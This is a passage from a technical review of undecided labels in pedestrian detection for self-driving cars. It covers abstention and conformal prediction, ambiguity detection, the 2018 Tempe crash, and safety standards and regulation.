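Annotation certainty can be high even when the diagnosis is in doubt, which is an important limit of the method. If 60% of all dermatologists would choose melanoma and 40% haemangioma, asking more of them pushes the certainty towards 1, because melanoma comes first in nearly every set of answers. The evaluator then knows precisely what dermatologists prefer, but not what the patient has. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who blamed only a little of the disagreement on mistakes and most of it on missing information,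 which more votes would not supply.

### Which remedies work on the road?

Expert annotators and adjudication panels, as used for medical images, can easily be used for street images too. EuroCity Persons already had a second team check the first team's work. Unlike most panels of doctors, a panel for street images can settle some disputes by adding a rule to the labelling guide, but it cannot settle what a dark shape at dusk is.

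The closest counterpart to a biopsy is better evidence about the same object, such as later video frames or data from another sensor. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites work that uses drones as reference sensors to measure a car's perception errors. A team can also stage scenes on a test track, where it knows what it has placed at the roadside. None of these methods helps when the ambiguity comes from the label's definition, as with the construction worker.

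Better evidence can narrow the range of possible miss rates. Suppose that later frames identify 90 of the 100 undecided objects in the example. The detector had flagged 54 of these, of which 40 turn out to be pedestrians. Of the 36 it had not flagged, 12 are pedestrians. The detector has now missed 21 of 952 known pedestrians. Depending on the last ten objects, its miss rate is between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with between 0.94% and 5.2% before. Some of those misses may have been unavoidable from the early frame alone, but the pedestrians were still at risk.

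The ten objects that stay undecided are probably not typical. Just as doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, a car mostly gets a close look at things it drives towards. A figure that disappears through a doorway may never come into clear view. So a tester should not assume that the detector does as well on these ten objects as on those that later frames identified.

Doctors can also wait to see how a patient's illness develops. Waiting is less informative on the road, because the drive is equally uneventful whether an unclear shape was a post or a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement. A collision or near miss would reveal that the shape was a person, but a project cannot plan to collect labels that way.

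When no reference exists at all, medical statisticians compare several imperfect tests with one another. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) traces this approach to a 1980 paper by Hui and Walter and applies it to the signals that lane-keeping systems in production cars give about themselves. With three yes-or-no tests, there are eight possible combinations of answers. Their shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often the condition occurs, how often each test detects it when it is present, and how often each test correctly rules it out. A tester can solve for all seven without ever learning the truth about a single case. (The Dawid–Skene method, which Beyer and colleagues used on ImageNet votes, belongs to the same family.)

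The basic version of this calculation assumes that, for a given true state, the tests make their mistakes independently. A camera-based detector and an annotator viewing the same dark frame do not, so the calculation could treat their shared mistake as the truth. Later versions of the method allow for some dependence. Mistakes made by different types of sensors should be less dependent, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* states that some pairs of sensors make completely uncorrelated errors. If three subsystems each made a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 100,000, independently of one another, two of them would be wrong in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours.

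That figure holds only if errors are independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested this assumption with neural networks that looked at three-dimensional digits from different directions. The study concludes that independence cannot be assumed, even when the networks use different sources of data. The result does not transfer directly to cameras, radar and laser scanners, which differ more from one another than two views of a digit do. Measuring how often those sensors fail together would again require some objects whose true class is known.

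## What a system should do when the label is undecided

A tester can leave ten objects undecided and report a range of miss rates, but a car approaching one of those objects has to brake, slow down or keep going. It can often take a suitable action without a settled label, because the right action also depends on how serious each mistake would be.

### Braking for something that may be a person

Suppose that the dark shape at the roadside is either a person who is about to step into the road or a post. Hitting a person costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, which costs 1 unit. If p is the probability that the shape is a person, braking has an expected cost of 1 − p and driving on has an expected cost of 1,000p. Braking is therefore cheaper when

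1,000p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

With an even split between "person" and "post", the average loss is 0.5 units for braking and 500 for driving on, so braking is clearly better. This holds even if only one person in a hundred would step out, because the chance of a collision is then 0.5%, still above the threshold for braking.

This caution causes many needless stops. Suppose a car passes 20 shapes an hour, each with a 0.2% chance of being a person who will step out. The rule makes it stop for all of them, so in 25 hours it stops 500 times, and on average 499 of those stops are needless. Under the assumed weights this is worthwhile, since 499 needless stops do less harm than hitting one person, which counts as 1,000 units. But few passengers would accept a stop every three minutes, and drivers behind would have to react to each one.

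The ratio of 1,000 to 1 also changes with the situation. With a lorry close behind, a sudden stop can kill, as SMIRK's hazard analysis recognised. If a needless stop is a tenth as bad as hitting a person, braking is the better choice only when the probability that the object is a person exceeds about 9%. A car can often avoid this choice by easing off early, which is much less dangerous than a full stop and gives the camera a few more frames. Those frames may settle the label if the ambiguity comes from the image.

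If the doubt is about the definition, as with the construction worker, the braking decision doesn't depend on the label, because hitting him does the same harm either way.

A threshold of 0.1% requires accurate small probabilities. To check whether shapes with a score of 0.1% are people one time in a thousand, a team would need tens of thousands of such shapes to find even a few dozen people. Annotators' votes cannot replace this check, because there are doubts about treating vote shares as probabilities, and the smallest share above zero that a panel of 50 can produce is 2%.

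### When the label changes the right action

Labels matter more when they change where the software expects someone to go. Suppose the cyclist at the red light starts six metres from the point where her path crosses the car's. She would reach it in 4 seconds walking at 1.5 metres per second, or in 1.2 seconds riding at 5 metres per second. A car that reaches the point after 1.2 seconds would hit her if she rode, but slowing down to arrive after 4 seconds would cause a collision if she walked. Stopping short of the point is safe in both cases.

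*PURSS* (2020) proposes a general method for planning under this kind of uncertainty, summarised in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022). The classifier sends the planner a "credible set", the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. The planner looks for an action that is safe for every class in the set.

In their example, a person is walking beside a bicycle, and the classifier assigns 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car". The top label is wrong, but the 95% credible set, {cyclist, pedestrian}, includes the right one. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often each class is correct, the true class is in the set at least 95% of the time, so an action that is safe for every class in the set is safe at least that often.

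Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that the car may be more cautious than necessary, and that sometimes no action is safe for every class. The 95% level is also too low for rare but serious mistakes. If a shape has a 96% chance of being a post and a 4% chance of being a person, the credible set contains only "post" and the car drives on. With the costs above, driving on costs 40 units on average and braking costs less than one. The level would have to be about 99.9% to match those costs, and the sets would then often contain more classes.

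In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) adjust the car's safety margins to account for uncertain perception. A car with perfect perception could calculate exactly how much room it needs. Their method chooses a margin large enough that the probability of needing more room stays below a set threshold. Someone still has to choose that threshold, but it limits a risk on the road rather than an error in a label.

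### When a classifier should abstain

A classifier can also refuse to commit to a label. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, shows when this pays. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost d. If the most probable class has probability m, answering has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the classifier should abstain when

1 − m > d, which means m < 1 − d.

A system can abstain when its probability of error would exceed a limit, d. If d is 0.2, it answers when one class has a probability of at least 80% and abstains on an even split between "person" and "post". With only two classes, it never abstains if d is above 0.5, because choosing the more probable class is wrong at most half the time.

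The same reasoning works when some mistakes are worse than others. If the penalty is 1,000 for wrongly answering "post", 1 for wrongly answering "person" and 0.3 for abstaining, the classifier should answer "post" only when the probability of a person is below 0.03%. It should answer "person" when that probability is above 70%, and abstain in between.

In a hospital, a doctor can take over when the classifier abstains. A moving car needs a default action, such as slowing down, and abstaining has the same drawbacks as that action. If the car brakes hard every time the classifier abstains, abstaining is no better than labelling every doubtful shape "person".

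Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss only if the network's probabilities are right. It also does not separate images whose label nobody could settle from images the network has not learned to recognise. The VisAlign results showed that common methods of abstaining often fail on both uncertain and unfamiliar images.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels without assuming that the scores are correct probabilities. A team first runs the classifier on calibration images, which were not used for training, and records the score of each image's correct label. If the team has 999 calibration images and accepts a 5% miss rate, it takes the 50th lowest of these scores as a threshold. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.12 and the dark shape gets 0.55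 for "post", 0.40 for "person" and 0.05 for "sign", the set is {post, person}.

The method guarantees that the set includes the correct label with at least 95% probability. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one produces large sets. The calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Images from a different city or season can break this condition.

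The 95% target is also an average over all images. If 95% of images are clear and their sets include the right label 97% of the time, the sets for the other 5% need to include it only 57% of the time to meet the target. A car could therefore meet the target overall even if its sets often miss the right label at dusk.

Disputed calibration labels weaken the guarantee further. Suppose that every calibration image shows a dark shape, that 60% of the shapes are posts and 40% are people, and that the classifier correctly gives each shape 0.6 for "post" and 0.4 for "person". If a large panel votes on each image, the majority label is always "post". Every recorded score is then 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 and every set contains only "post". These sets always include the majority label but include the true class only 60% of the time. If the calibration labels were the true classes, the threshold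 would be 0.4 and every set would contain both classes.

Stutz found both the 10% average shortfall on skin conditions described earlier and the same effect in artificial data with three overlapping classes. Monte Carlo conformal prediction corrects this by replacing the majority label with several labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. If 60% of annotators choose "post", about 60% of the draws for that image are "post". The threshold then reflects the minority opinion too.

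Drawing several labels per image in Stutz's method weakens the guarantee, because those labels are not exchangeable with a single label for a new image. Drawing only one label per image preserves the full guarantee, but the result depends more on which labels happen to be drawn. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), using all the draws doubles the permitted rate of misses, so a 95% guarantee becomes 90%. The paper restores the 95% guarantee with e-values, a different statistical measure of evidence.

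Even then, the guarantee covers the labels that experts would give, and Stutz stresses that nobody can guarantee coverage of the true labels without ever observing them. If all the experts mistake distant people for posts, the sets can exclude "person" and still meet their target. For the construction worker, there may be no true label apart from how annotators read the guide, so a set that reflects their readings is the most any method could offer.

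### Do uncertainty scores detect ambiguity?

All of these methods depend on the classifier giving ambiguous images less certain scores than clear ones. Ordinary test sets are poor for checking this because they contain few ambiguous images. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 handwritten digits, out of 10,000 in MNIST's test set, that a standard classifier scored with the least certainty. They considered only 18 possibly ambiguous, and many of the others were clear digits.

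The researchers therefore built AmbiGuess, a program that generates ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, such as 0 and 7, it trains a network to compress images into two numbers and redraw them from those numbers. Training pushes the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them. AmbiGuess picks points in the gap, draws the matching images and estimates the probability that each image belongs to each class. It keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25. They made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for MNIST, and as many for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

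They then trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous test digits, the classifiers' top choice matched the label 53% of the time, and their top two were the intended pair of classes 95% of the time, so their uncertainty was mostly between the right two classes. For Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 51% and 87%.

Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors, programs that try to flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. They measured each one by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen doubtful image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect supervisor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for three of them, first on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST.

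| Supervisor | Ambiguous images | Corrupted images | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the softmax scores | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| MDSA, which compares the network's internal activity with that seen in training | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Error in redrawing the image | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

Simple measures based on the softmax scores detected ambiguity best, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.97. MDSA and two similar supervisors, which look for unfamiliar inputs, scored between 0.16 and 0.48 because they rated ambiguous images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. A team that tested MDSA only on corrupted images would conclude that it works well and miss this weakness. A project therefore needs more than one kind of supervisor and more than one kind of test.

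The high softmax results may not hold in a car. The classifiers were trained on thousands of ambiguous images from the same generator, and most developers have no such collection. Because of this training, the ambiguous images also resembled the training data, so detectors of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag them. On natural photographs and facial expressions, Singh and Pakrashi found only a weak to moderate correlation between classifiers' uncertainty and human disagreement.

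Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 generated images from each dataset themselves, rather than having a panel of people label them. They found a few failures, such as an obvious 0 that AmbiGuess had labelled as a mixture of 0 and 1. Some of the clothing images also mix classes that nobody would confuse in practice, such as a shoe and a bag. For road scenes, the researchers suggest generating only realistic pairs, such as a pick-up and an SUV.

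### Vision-language models that answer too readily

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they can respond that an image does not show enough to answer the question. Studies from 2026 found that small open models often answer anyway, but that training can change this.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a set of 20,151 questions about recorded drives. Each question comes in two versions, one with the camera views needed to answer it and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a vehicle is moving. The model should answer the first version and abstain on the second.

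Without special training, five models answered between 30% and 71% of the test questions that lacked the necessary evidence. The best, Gemma-4-12B, was right on 67% of the questions with enough evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it in only 44% of the question pairs. Measuring only accuracy can miss a failure to abstain. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the motion questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it did both in only about 1% of the motion pairs.

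After training on matched pairs, both models handled about 82% of the pairs correctly, and Gemma answered without enough evidence less than 1% of the time. The training and test questions came from different scenes but followed the same templates, so these results may overstate the models' performance on other questions. Nguyen and colleagues excluded cases that stayed ambiguous after human review. DriveAnswer therefore tests whether a model detects missing evidence, not what it does when people disagree about the meaning of a class.

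Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *HumblePRM*, trained models to abstain on images that could be read as either harmless or dangerous, such as unlabelled capsules that might be vitamins or illegal drugs. Ordinary training rewards only the final response. HumblePRM, a small scoring model, separately rewards describing the image accurately and judging soundly whether that description supports a conclusion. It penalises a model that correctly notes the missing label but then confidently treats the capsules as vitamins.

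On 931 ambiguous image-question pairs, the small model Qwen 3.5 2B abstained because of the ambiguity 48.7% of the time before training and 61.6% afterwards. When it was trained on final responses alone, the rate was 48.3%. Both kinds of training raised accuracy on clear images from about 47% to 54%. A second model, Gemma 4 E4B, abstained on 59.0% of the ambiguous pairs before training and 63.6% afterwards.

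These levels depend heavily on the scoring. Under another scheme, the Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 21.8% to 91.1% on the ambiguous images, and from 0.3% to 4.8% on clear, safe ones. Three AI models chose the ambiguous images by unanimous vote, and one of them also graded the answers. Reddy and colleagues did not check either step against human judgments, so the results measure how closely the trained models agree with other models about what is ambiguous.

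*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied a different ambiguity, in which a question does not specify an object, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. The label is not undecided, because everyone can see what each man is holding, but there is the same trade-off between answering and holding back. Instructions, combined with a change to the models' internal activity, led three models to ask for clarification or list several answers for 86% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66% of clear ones. Adding a classifier that first checked whether each question was ambiguous reduced these rates to 74% and 17%. On average, the share of questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

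### The crash in Tempe

The fatal crash mentioned at the start, in which self-driving software kept changing a pedestrian's label, happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

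| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
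| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels did harm because of how the software used them. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and treated them as stationary. The sensors had tracked her for more than four seconds before the software predicted that she would be in the car's way.

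The usual labelling rules count someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, so her label was settled. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view and that the streetlights lit the road well enough. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to see her and avoid the crash or reduce its force. A person watching the road would have recognised her, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. This also shows a limit of credible sets, which protect a pedestrian only if the classifier gives "pedestrian" enough probability for the set to include it.

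The car could have stopped in time even without the right label. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. Braking within the software's own limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop. But the software predicted that the supposed bicycle would stay out of the car's lane, so it did not brake.

Uber's automated driving system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

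The labels were only one cause of the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for how it supervised its operators and for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and to brake even when braking can only soften an impact. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

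### Hazards without class names

One response to such failures is to define a hazard by the space it occupies and how it moves, whatever its class. The car tracks every solid object, predicts where it will be over the next few seconds and avoids that space. Herzberg moved at about walking pace, covering roughly nine metres between the first detection and the impact. If the software had kept her past positions and extended that motion, it could have predicted, without classifying her as a pedestrian or a bicycle, that she would enter the car's lane.

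This approach makes many disputes about definitions irrelevant to collision avoidance. A wheelchair user occupies the same space whether labelled a pedestrian or a rider, and the label of a child on a scooter can change with every push without affecting the child's recorded motion. The approach also gives testers a more definite ground truth, because they can measure an object's position and speed with other sensors even when annotators cannot agree on its class.

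But an object's current motion does not always show what it will do next. A child waiting at the kerb and a post of the same size both stand still. The car should slow down for the child, who may run into the road, so it must detect that the object may be a person. In Tempe, the software already had a class-free category, "other", but it handled those objects badly because it predicted that they would stay where they were. If the software instead treated every unidentified object as something that might move at running speed, it would protect the child but also slow the car down for every post.

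Occupied space is also a poor guide to harm. A drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam can look like an obstacle, and braking hard for it is dangerous. When a collision is unavoidable, it matters a great deal whether the object is a cardboard box or a person. A rule that ignores harmless objects would again need a class boundary, with borderline cases between a twig the car can drive over and a branch it must avoid.

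The approach also does not supply missing evidence. In thick fog, an image may not show whether anything is there at all, let alone whether it is a person or a post. Radar or a laser scanner can help, but the car still needs a threshold for treating a faint signal as an object. The expected-cost calculation applies to that threshold too, again weighing missed people against needless stops.

A car's software can track and avoid every solid object whatever its label, and also treat even a small probability of "person" as a reason to slow down near an object that is standing still. A wrong or changing label could then make the car too cautious or not cautious enough, but the software would keep its record of an object moving into the car's path.

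## Standards, regulation and the safety case

A car that slows near an ambiguous shape may be acting safely, but its manufacturer still has to show this, usually by following published standards. Four matter most for a pedestrian detector. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for self-driving vehicles.

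### Hazards with and without a fault

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from malfunctions, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. It also requires a safety case (Burton, Habli and colleagues, *Mind the Gaps*, 2019). A malfunction is a departure from a well-defined function, so engineers can recognise one only if they know what the system should have done. If a working camera and program label a dark shape at dusk "post", nothing has malfunctioned, even if the shape is a person.

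ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its performance or specification is not good enough. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard's chain of causes, in which a "triggering condition" exposes a weakness in a component, the component produces a poor output, and the car may then behave dangerously.

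Undecided labels can start such a chain. Suppose a labelling guide doesn't mention wheelchairs, and half the annotators label wheelchair users "rider". The detector learns to do the same. When a wheelchair user crosses the road ahead, the software predicts that she will move at a cyclist's speed and clear the lane in time, so the car doesn't slow down enough. The annotators followed the guide and every part of the car worked, but the specification was incomplete. In the case of the dark shape, the weakness is the camera's limited performance, and dusk is the triggering condition.

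A poor output does not always cause harm. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, so the car still stops. Whether the wheelchair user is labelled a pedestrian or a rider does not matter if the car stops for both. ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep checking this once the cars are on the road.

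ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, including their training and test data. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, but sets no minimum performance levels. A project can use either ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 to record which labels its annotators could not settle and why the car is safe despite them.

### The gap between intention and specification

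Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want a system to do and what its written specification requires. They trace the gap to an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a manufacturer wants a car that does not hit people, but the specification might require the detector to find 96% of pedestrians, as the labelling guide defines them. Everyone intends the car to protect wheelchair users, but if the guide's definition leaves them out, a detector that misses them could still meet the specification.

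*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) says that people can only partly define the goals of autonomous systems, and that human drivers fill in the details as they go. For example, a driver can stop for someone in a wheelchair without knowing whether the wheelchair counts as a vehicle.

Burton and colleagues argue that training a network on examples only moves the gap, since someone must still show that the trained network does what people intended. In their example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to people, it gives 26% for "human" and 67% for "road sign".

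They call the second answer a misclassification, which assumes the object is a person. If it were the dark shape, nobody could say which answer was closer to the truth, but the sudden change would still be a problem for the rest of the software.

Manufacturers can narrow the gap by restricting cars to roads they have mapped and studied, using machine learning only for narrow tasks, and checking its results against other sensors. They can also have traffic lights transmit their status, so that the car does not have to rely on an image to distinguish a lit lamp from one that is only reflecting the sun. Burton and colleagues point out that such measures limit what the car can do or require more components. The measures mostly reduce image-based ambiguity. Driving only in daylight, for example, makes dark shapes rarer but does not settle whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

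### A risk model in which every object has a class

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) divides uncertainty into three types so that engineers can choose a suitable response to each. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in a model, such as whether the next object will be a car or a pedestrian. Epistemic uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge, such as not knowing exactly how often a classifier misses pedestrians. Ontological uncertainty comes from things the model leaves out because nobody thought of them.

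Their worked example is a camera with a classifier designed for cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else, which they call "unknown". For both cars and pedestrians, the classifier gives the right label with probability 0.9 and reports nothing with probability 0.045. For unknown objects, it reports nothing with probability 0.7. If it reports nothing when an object is present, the chance that it has missed a pedestrian is therefore

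(0.3 × 0.045) / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 12%

(This is approximate, because the probabilities that Gansch and Adee give for unknown objects add up to only 0.9.)

The model assigns every object exactly one true class, so it can represent the dark shape, which really is a person or something else, but not the construction worker. He is not "unknown" in the sense used here, since the developers may have discussed him for weeks, and more observations would not settle his class. A project could add a fourth state, "the guide does not decide", and estimate how often it occurs.

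Gansch and Adee also list four ways to deal with uncertainty, which work for undecided labels too.

| Response | Dark shape at dusk | Construction worker |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent it | Drive only in daylight | Use one class, "person", for everyone |
| Remove it | Identify the shape from later frames when building the test set | Add a rule to the labelling guide |
| Tolerate it | Use radar as well, and slow down | Make the car equally careful under either label |
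| Forecast it | Estimate how often such shapes appear | Estimate how many cases the guide leaves open |

Prevention is the recommended first step because it makes further measures unnecessary. This is easy for the construction worker. Using a single class, "person", avoids the dispute, although the software must then predict his path from something other than his class. Preventing images of dark shapes, however, means not driving at dusk.

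### Labels in a catalogue of safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues list 14 "safety concerns", the underlying reasons a neural network may fail in a car's perception system. One is poor label quality, which can make a network look better or worse than it is. They call perfect labelling "an elusive goal", because labels depend on the driving environment and on instructions that people write. Another concern is a mismatch between what people intended, what they specified and what the network learned. This mismatch was not in the original list of nine concerns from 2020.

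The catalogue covers part of the problem of undecided labels. It notes that a single type of sensor may not provide enough information to learn some cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian. It also mentions electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets, so detectors would generally label their riders as pedestrians. Whether that label is wrong depends on the guide's rule for scooters.

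But the catalogue has no separate entry for labels that people cannot settle. A team using it could record the image of the construction worker as poor labelling and send it back to the annotators, who cannot fix the guide. Czarnecki and Salay's seven factors make this mistake less likely, because unclear class definitions and annotators' errors are separate factors.

| Work | Where an undecided label fits | Does it allow for there being no correct label? |
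|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nowhere, because nothing has malfunctioned | No, it relies on a well-defined function |
| ISO 21448 | Among limits of performance or specification | It leaves room for this, because the specification itself can be inadequate |
| Burton and colleagues | In the semantic gap | Yes in principle, but their pedestrian example has a right answer |
| Gansch and Adee | Under uncertainty about the true class, if there is one | No, every object is a car, a pedestrian or unknown |
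| Abrecht and colleagues | Under label quality or mismatched intentions | In part, because labels depend on instructions that people write |

### What "free of errors" means in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, training, validation and test data must suit the system's purpose and represent its conditions of use well enough. The data must also be complete and free of errors, but only "to the best extent possible". Recital 67, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, includes labels in this requirement. The Commission's original proposal required error-free data without that qualification, a standard that no large image collection could have met.

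The Act does not define an error in a label, and the word has at least three possible readings. Under the first, a label is an error if it does not match the facts. If the dark shape was a person, the label "post" is an error, even if nobody can tell from the frame. The qualification would probably excuse a team that had only that frame, but perhaps not one that had the rest of the video and never looked at it. This reading does not settle the case of the construction worker, which lacks a rule rather than a fact.

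On the second reading, a label is an error if it departs from the labelling guide. This is easy to check, but it favours vague guides, because fewer labels then count as errors. For example, if the guide does not mention wheelchairs, no label for a wheelchair user can break its rules.

Under the third reading, a label is an error if it records more than anyone knows. Labelling the dark shape "person" would be an error, but labelling it "undecided, too dark" would not. This reading suits undecided labels best and fits other parts of Article 10, which require developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and explain how to address those gaps. Deleting every undecided object may reduce errors, but it also makes the data less complete.

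Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* page lists the EU's motor vehicle regulations in Section B of that annex, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page shows that only a few other articles of the Act apply to products in that section. The Act affects cars indirectly. Under the provision set out on the European Commission's *Article 109* page, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, into account when it adopts certain detailed vehicle rules for AI safety components. This provision has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission, not manufacturers.

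| Product | Does Article 10 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Only indirectly, through vehicle rules | Depends on those rules |
| Detector in factory machinery | Not directly, since the 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B | Depends on machinery rules |
| Skin-image classifier in a high-risk medical device | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk system for a use listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

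The amendment postponed both dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives reasons that include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. High-risk systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older skin-image classifier whose developers never met the data-quality duty.

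### A competent and careful driver

Rules for automated driving set a standard for the whole car. A draft that a United Nations working party adopted in January 2026 requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The final rules of June 2026 keep the comparison with a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). They also require manufacturers to have audited safety management, monitor their cars' performance and record safety-relevant data.

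One version of the rules is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. The regulation will then apply in every country that belongs to the underlying agreement and has not opted out (United Nations, 2026).

The comparison with a careful human driver concerns how a car drives, not how it labels what it sees. A careful driver who can't tell whether a dark shape is a person slows down. A manufacturer therefore cannot excuse a collision by showing that annotators could not label the frame, because a careful driver might have avoided it without knowing what the shape was. Matching a human driver is not enough either if the remaining risk is unreasonable, for example because radar would have detected the person.

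But "competent and careful" is vague too. Suppose one assessor thinks such a driver would pass the dark shape at 50 km/h, and another thinks the driver would slow to 30. The shape turns out to be a person, who steps out 20 metres ahead. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 6 m/s², a driver going at 30 km/h stops after about 14 metres. At 50 km/h, the driver needs about 30 metres and hits the person at roughly 39 km/h. A car that hits the person at 35 km/h has done better than the first assessor's driver and much worse than the second's. The assessors now disagree about how careful a driver should be instead of how to label an image, but that is at least the right question to settle.

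### A safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its detector, as part of the whole car, does not expose people to unreasonable risk when the car is driven in one town, by day and at dusk, at up to 50 km/h. The argument needs at least six supporting claims, and undecided labels affect all of them.

| Claim | Evidence | What the manufacturer should declare |
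|---|---|---|
| The class "person" covers everyone outside a car whom it could injure | The labelling guide, and a trial with borderline examples | Cases that the guide leaves open, such as someone leaning out of a parked van |
| The detector works in the permitted conditions | Limits on fog, rain and darkness, and recordings from the town | How often labels are undecided in each condition |
| The data represent these conditions | Collection records and checks on labels | The number of undecided labels, the reason for each, and any removed from training |
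| The detector misses at most 4% of people | A test on data its developers have not seen | The range of miss rates that the undecided labels allow |
| The car acts safely when the detector is unsure | Staged tests with dummies and posts at dusk | Situations in which no action is safe, and the number of needless stops |
| The other claims remain true after release | Regular samples of recordings from cars in use | New kinds of undecided cases, and the level that triggers a review |

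The class in this argument is "person", because the car must avoid riders and wheelchair users as well as people on foot. This settles many disputes before any annotator sees an image. If another part of the software has to distinguish riders from other people, the manufacturer has to make a separate argument for that.

In the second claim, an average can hide differences in how often labels are undecided. Suppose half of the test objects come from daytime and half from dusk, and annotators cannot settle 4% of the daytime labels and 16% of the dusk labels. The overall figure is 10%, which describes neither condition. Given the 16% figure, the manufacturer might decide that the vehicle should not drive at dusk, or should drive more slowly then.

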